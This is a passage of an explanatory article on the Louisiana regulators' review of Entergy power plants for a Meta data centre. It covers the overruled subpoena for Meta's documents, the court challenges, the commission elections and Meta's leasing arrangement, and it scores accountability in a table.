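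Meta asked the judge to cancel the subpoena, arguing that it was invalid. It also asked the commissioners to review her order, arguing that the order would cause irreparable injury. The judge refused to cancel the subpoena but passed the request for review to the commissioners.

According to a transcript of the Louisiana Public Service Commission's meeting on 12 August (2026), Skrmetta, the chairman, wanted to put off the decision until September. Lewis objected that the commission should not move quickly only when that suited Entergy and Meta. Coussan agreed to decide that day, then moved to overrule the judge. The motion passed 3 to 1, with Campbell absent, according to the commission's *Minutes from August 12, 2026 Open Session* (2026). More than 20 people had spoken in favour of the subpoena. WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer declined to appear before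 the commissioners.

Arbaje writes that none of the three commissioners in the majority explained why the judge was wrong, either at the meeting or in their written order. He is an analyst for one of the parties, so a journalist should read the order before repeating this. The commissioners could have argued that they regulate Entergy, not Meta, and that Entergy has to prove its own case. They could also have argued that a minimum bill makes Meta pay even if it uses less power than it predicted. But neither argument shows whether the plants are the right size or whether the jobs justify the risk.

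Confidentiality is a weaker reason for refusing. Entergy has argued that publishing sensitive market information could harm the company and its customers. But in 2025 it gave the commission's staff a full copy of the settlement papers and made them available to parties who had signed confidentiality agreements. Meta could have supplied its calculations on the same terms.

In late September the environmental law group Earthjustice appealed to a state district court in Baton Rouge on behalf of the two groups. It called the commission's decision "arbitrary and capricious" and asked the court to restore the judge's order and halt the case until Meta complies. As of early December, the commission's August vote was still the latest reported ruling on the documents.

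### How can we get rid of it?

**The commission** can refuse the next seven plants on 16 December or approve them with conditions. It has less power over the first three, which it has already found to be in the public interest. After Entergy finishes them, the commission will review the costs and can refuse to let Entergy recover money it spent imprudently. Burke told WWNO that such refusals are "wildly unusual".

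**Voters** elect the five commissioners. On 3 November they chose Stephanie Hilferty and John Atkins, both Republicans, to replace Skrmetta and Campbell, who had reached their term limits. WWNO's *Louisiana PSC election results* (2026) describes both departing members as steadfast supporters of the project. Skrmetta and Campbell will still vote on 16 December, because their successors won't yet have taken office. The timing could matter, because the two newcomers would form a majority if they sided with Lewis. They may not, and Hilferty received more than $137,000 from people and groups connected to companies she will regulate, including Entergy.

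**Courts** could stop the vote or strike down the fast-track rule. On 9 November McAnn's landowners' group and two others sued the commission, relying on a 1977 Louisiana Supreme Court decision that it must give notice of a rule change and let people comment. On 2 December they asked a judge to halt the vote (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). News reports had not mentioned a ruling by early December. If the groups win, Entergy could still seek bids or ask for a one-off exemption, as it did in 2025, so a victory might only delay the plants.

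**Meta** can leave the project most easily. Peterson called Entergy's application "one of several factors needed" for the expansion, which does not commit Meta to building it. In October 2025 Meta put the first site into a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80%. Meta rents the site back on leases that initially last four years. Ending a lease would not by itself end the 15-year electricity contract, but the short leases make leaving easier. Meta guaranteed the venture part of the site's value for 16 years, which is longer than its contract for the first three plants.

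The Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the commission to investigate this arrangement, including whether Entergy knew about it before the August 2025 vote and kept it from the commission, according to *February's LPSC meeting agenda* by the Alliance for Affordable Energy.

None of these routes removes the people who run Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

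### Scoring the answers

The table applies the four-part test of Rosenbacke and colleagues to the public record.

| Question | Name | Date | Number | Tested stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What power? | Partly: Peterson speaks for Meta, but may not be the person who decides | Yes: Entergy applied on 25 March 2026 | Partly: the plants' size, but not how Meta calculated its demand | No |
| From where? | Yes: Coussan proposed the fast-track rule | Yes: 17 December 2025 | Partly: the tax total comes from an opponent | No: the lawsuit is undecided |
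| In whose interests? | Partly: Entergy's chief executive, Phillip May, defends the deal | Partly: the contracts' lengths are public, but not their full terms | No: outsiders can't check the savings or the termination fee | No: the cost review comes after construction |
| To whom? | Yes: three commissioners overruled the judge | Yes: 12 August 2026 | No: Meta's documents remain private | Yes, but it failed: the commission reversed the judge's order |
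| How removed? | Yes: the five commissioners | Yes: the vote on 16 December | No: the cost of leaving is secret | No: nobody has stopped a plant |

Under the strict version of the test, all five answers count as non-answers because each is missing at least one part. This is harsh on Entergy, whose filings give far more detail than a company's annual report would. Most of the gaps concern Meta or the contract.

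A commissioner could close several of these gaps before voting. She could ask Entergy to publish the termination fee as a percentage of the plants' cost, and ask Meta to name the executive who approved the demand forecast. She could also make approval conditional on Meta paying off the next seven plants before its contract ends. Spreading the remaining $3.4 billion over 20 years would add $170 million a year to Meta's bill.
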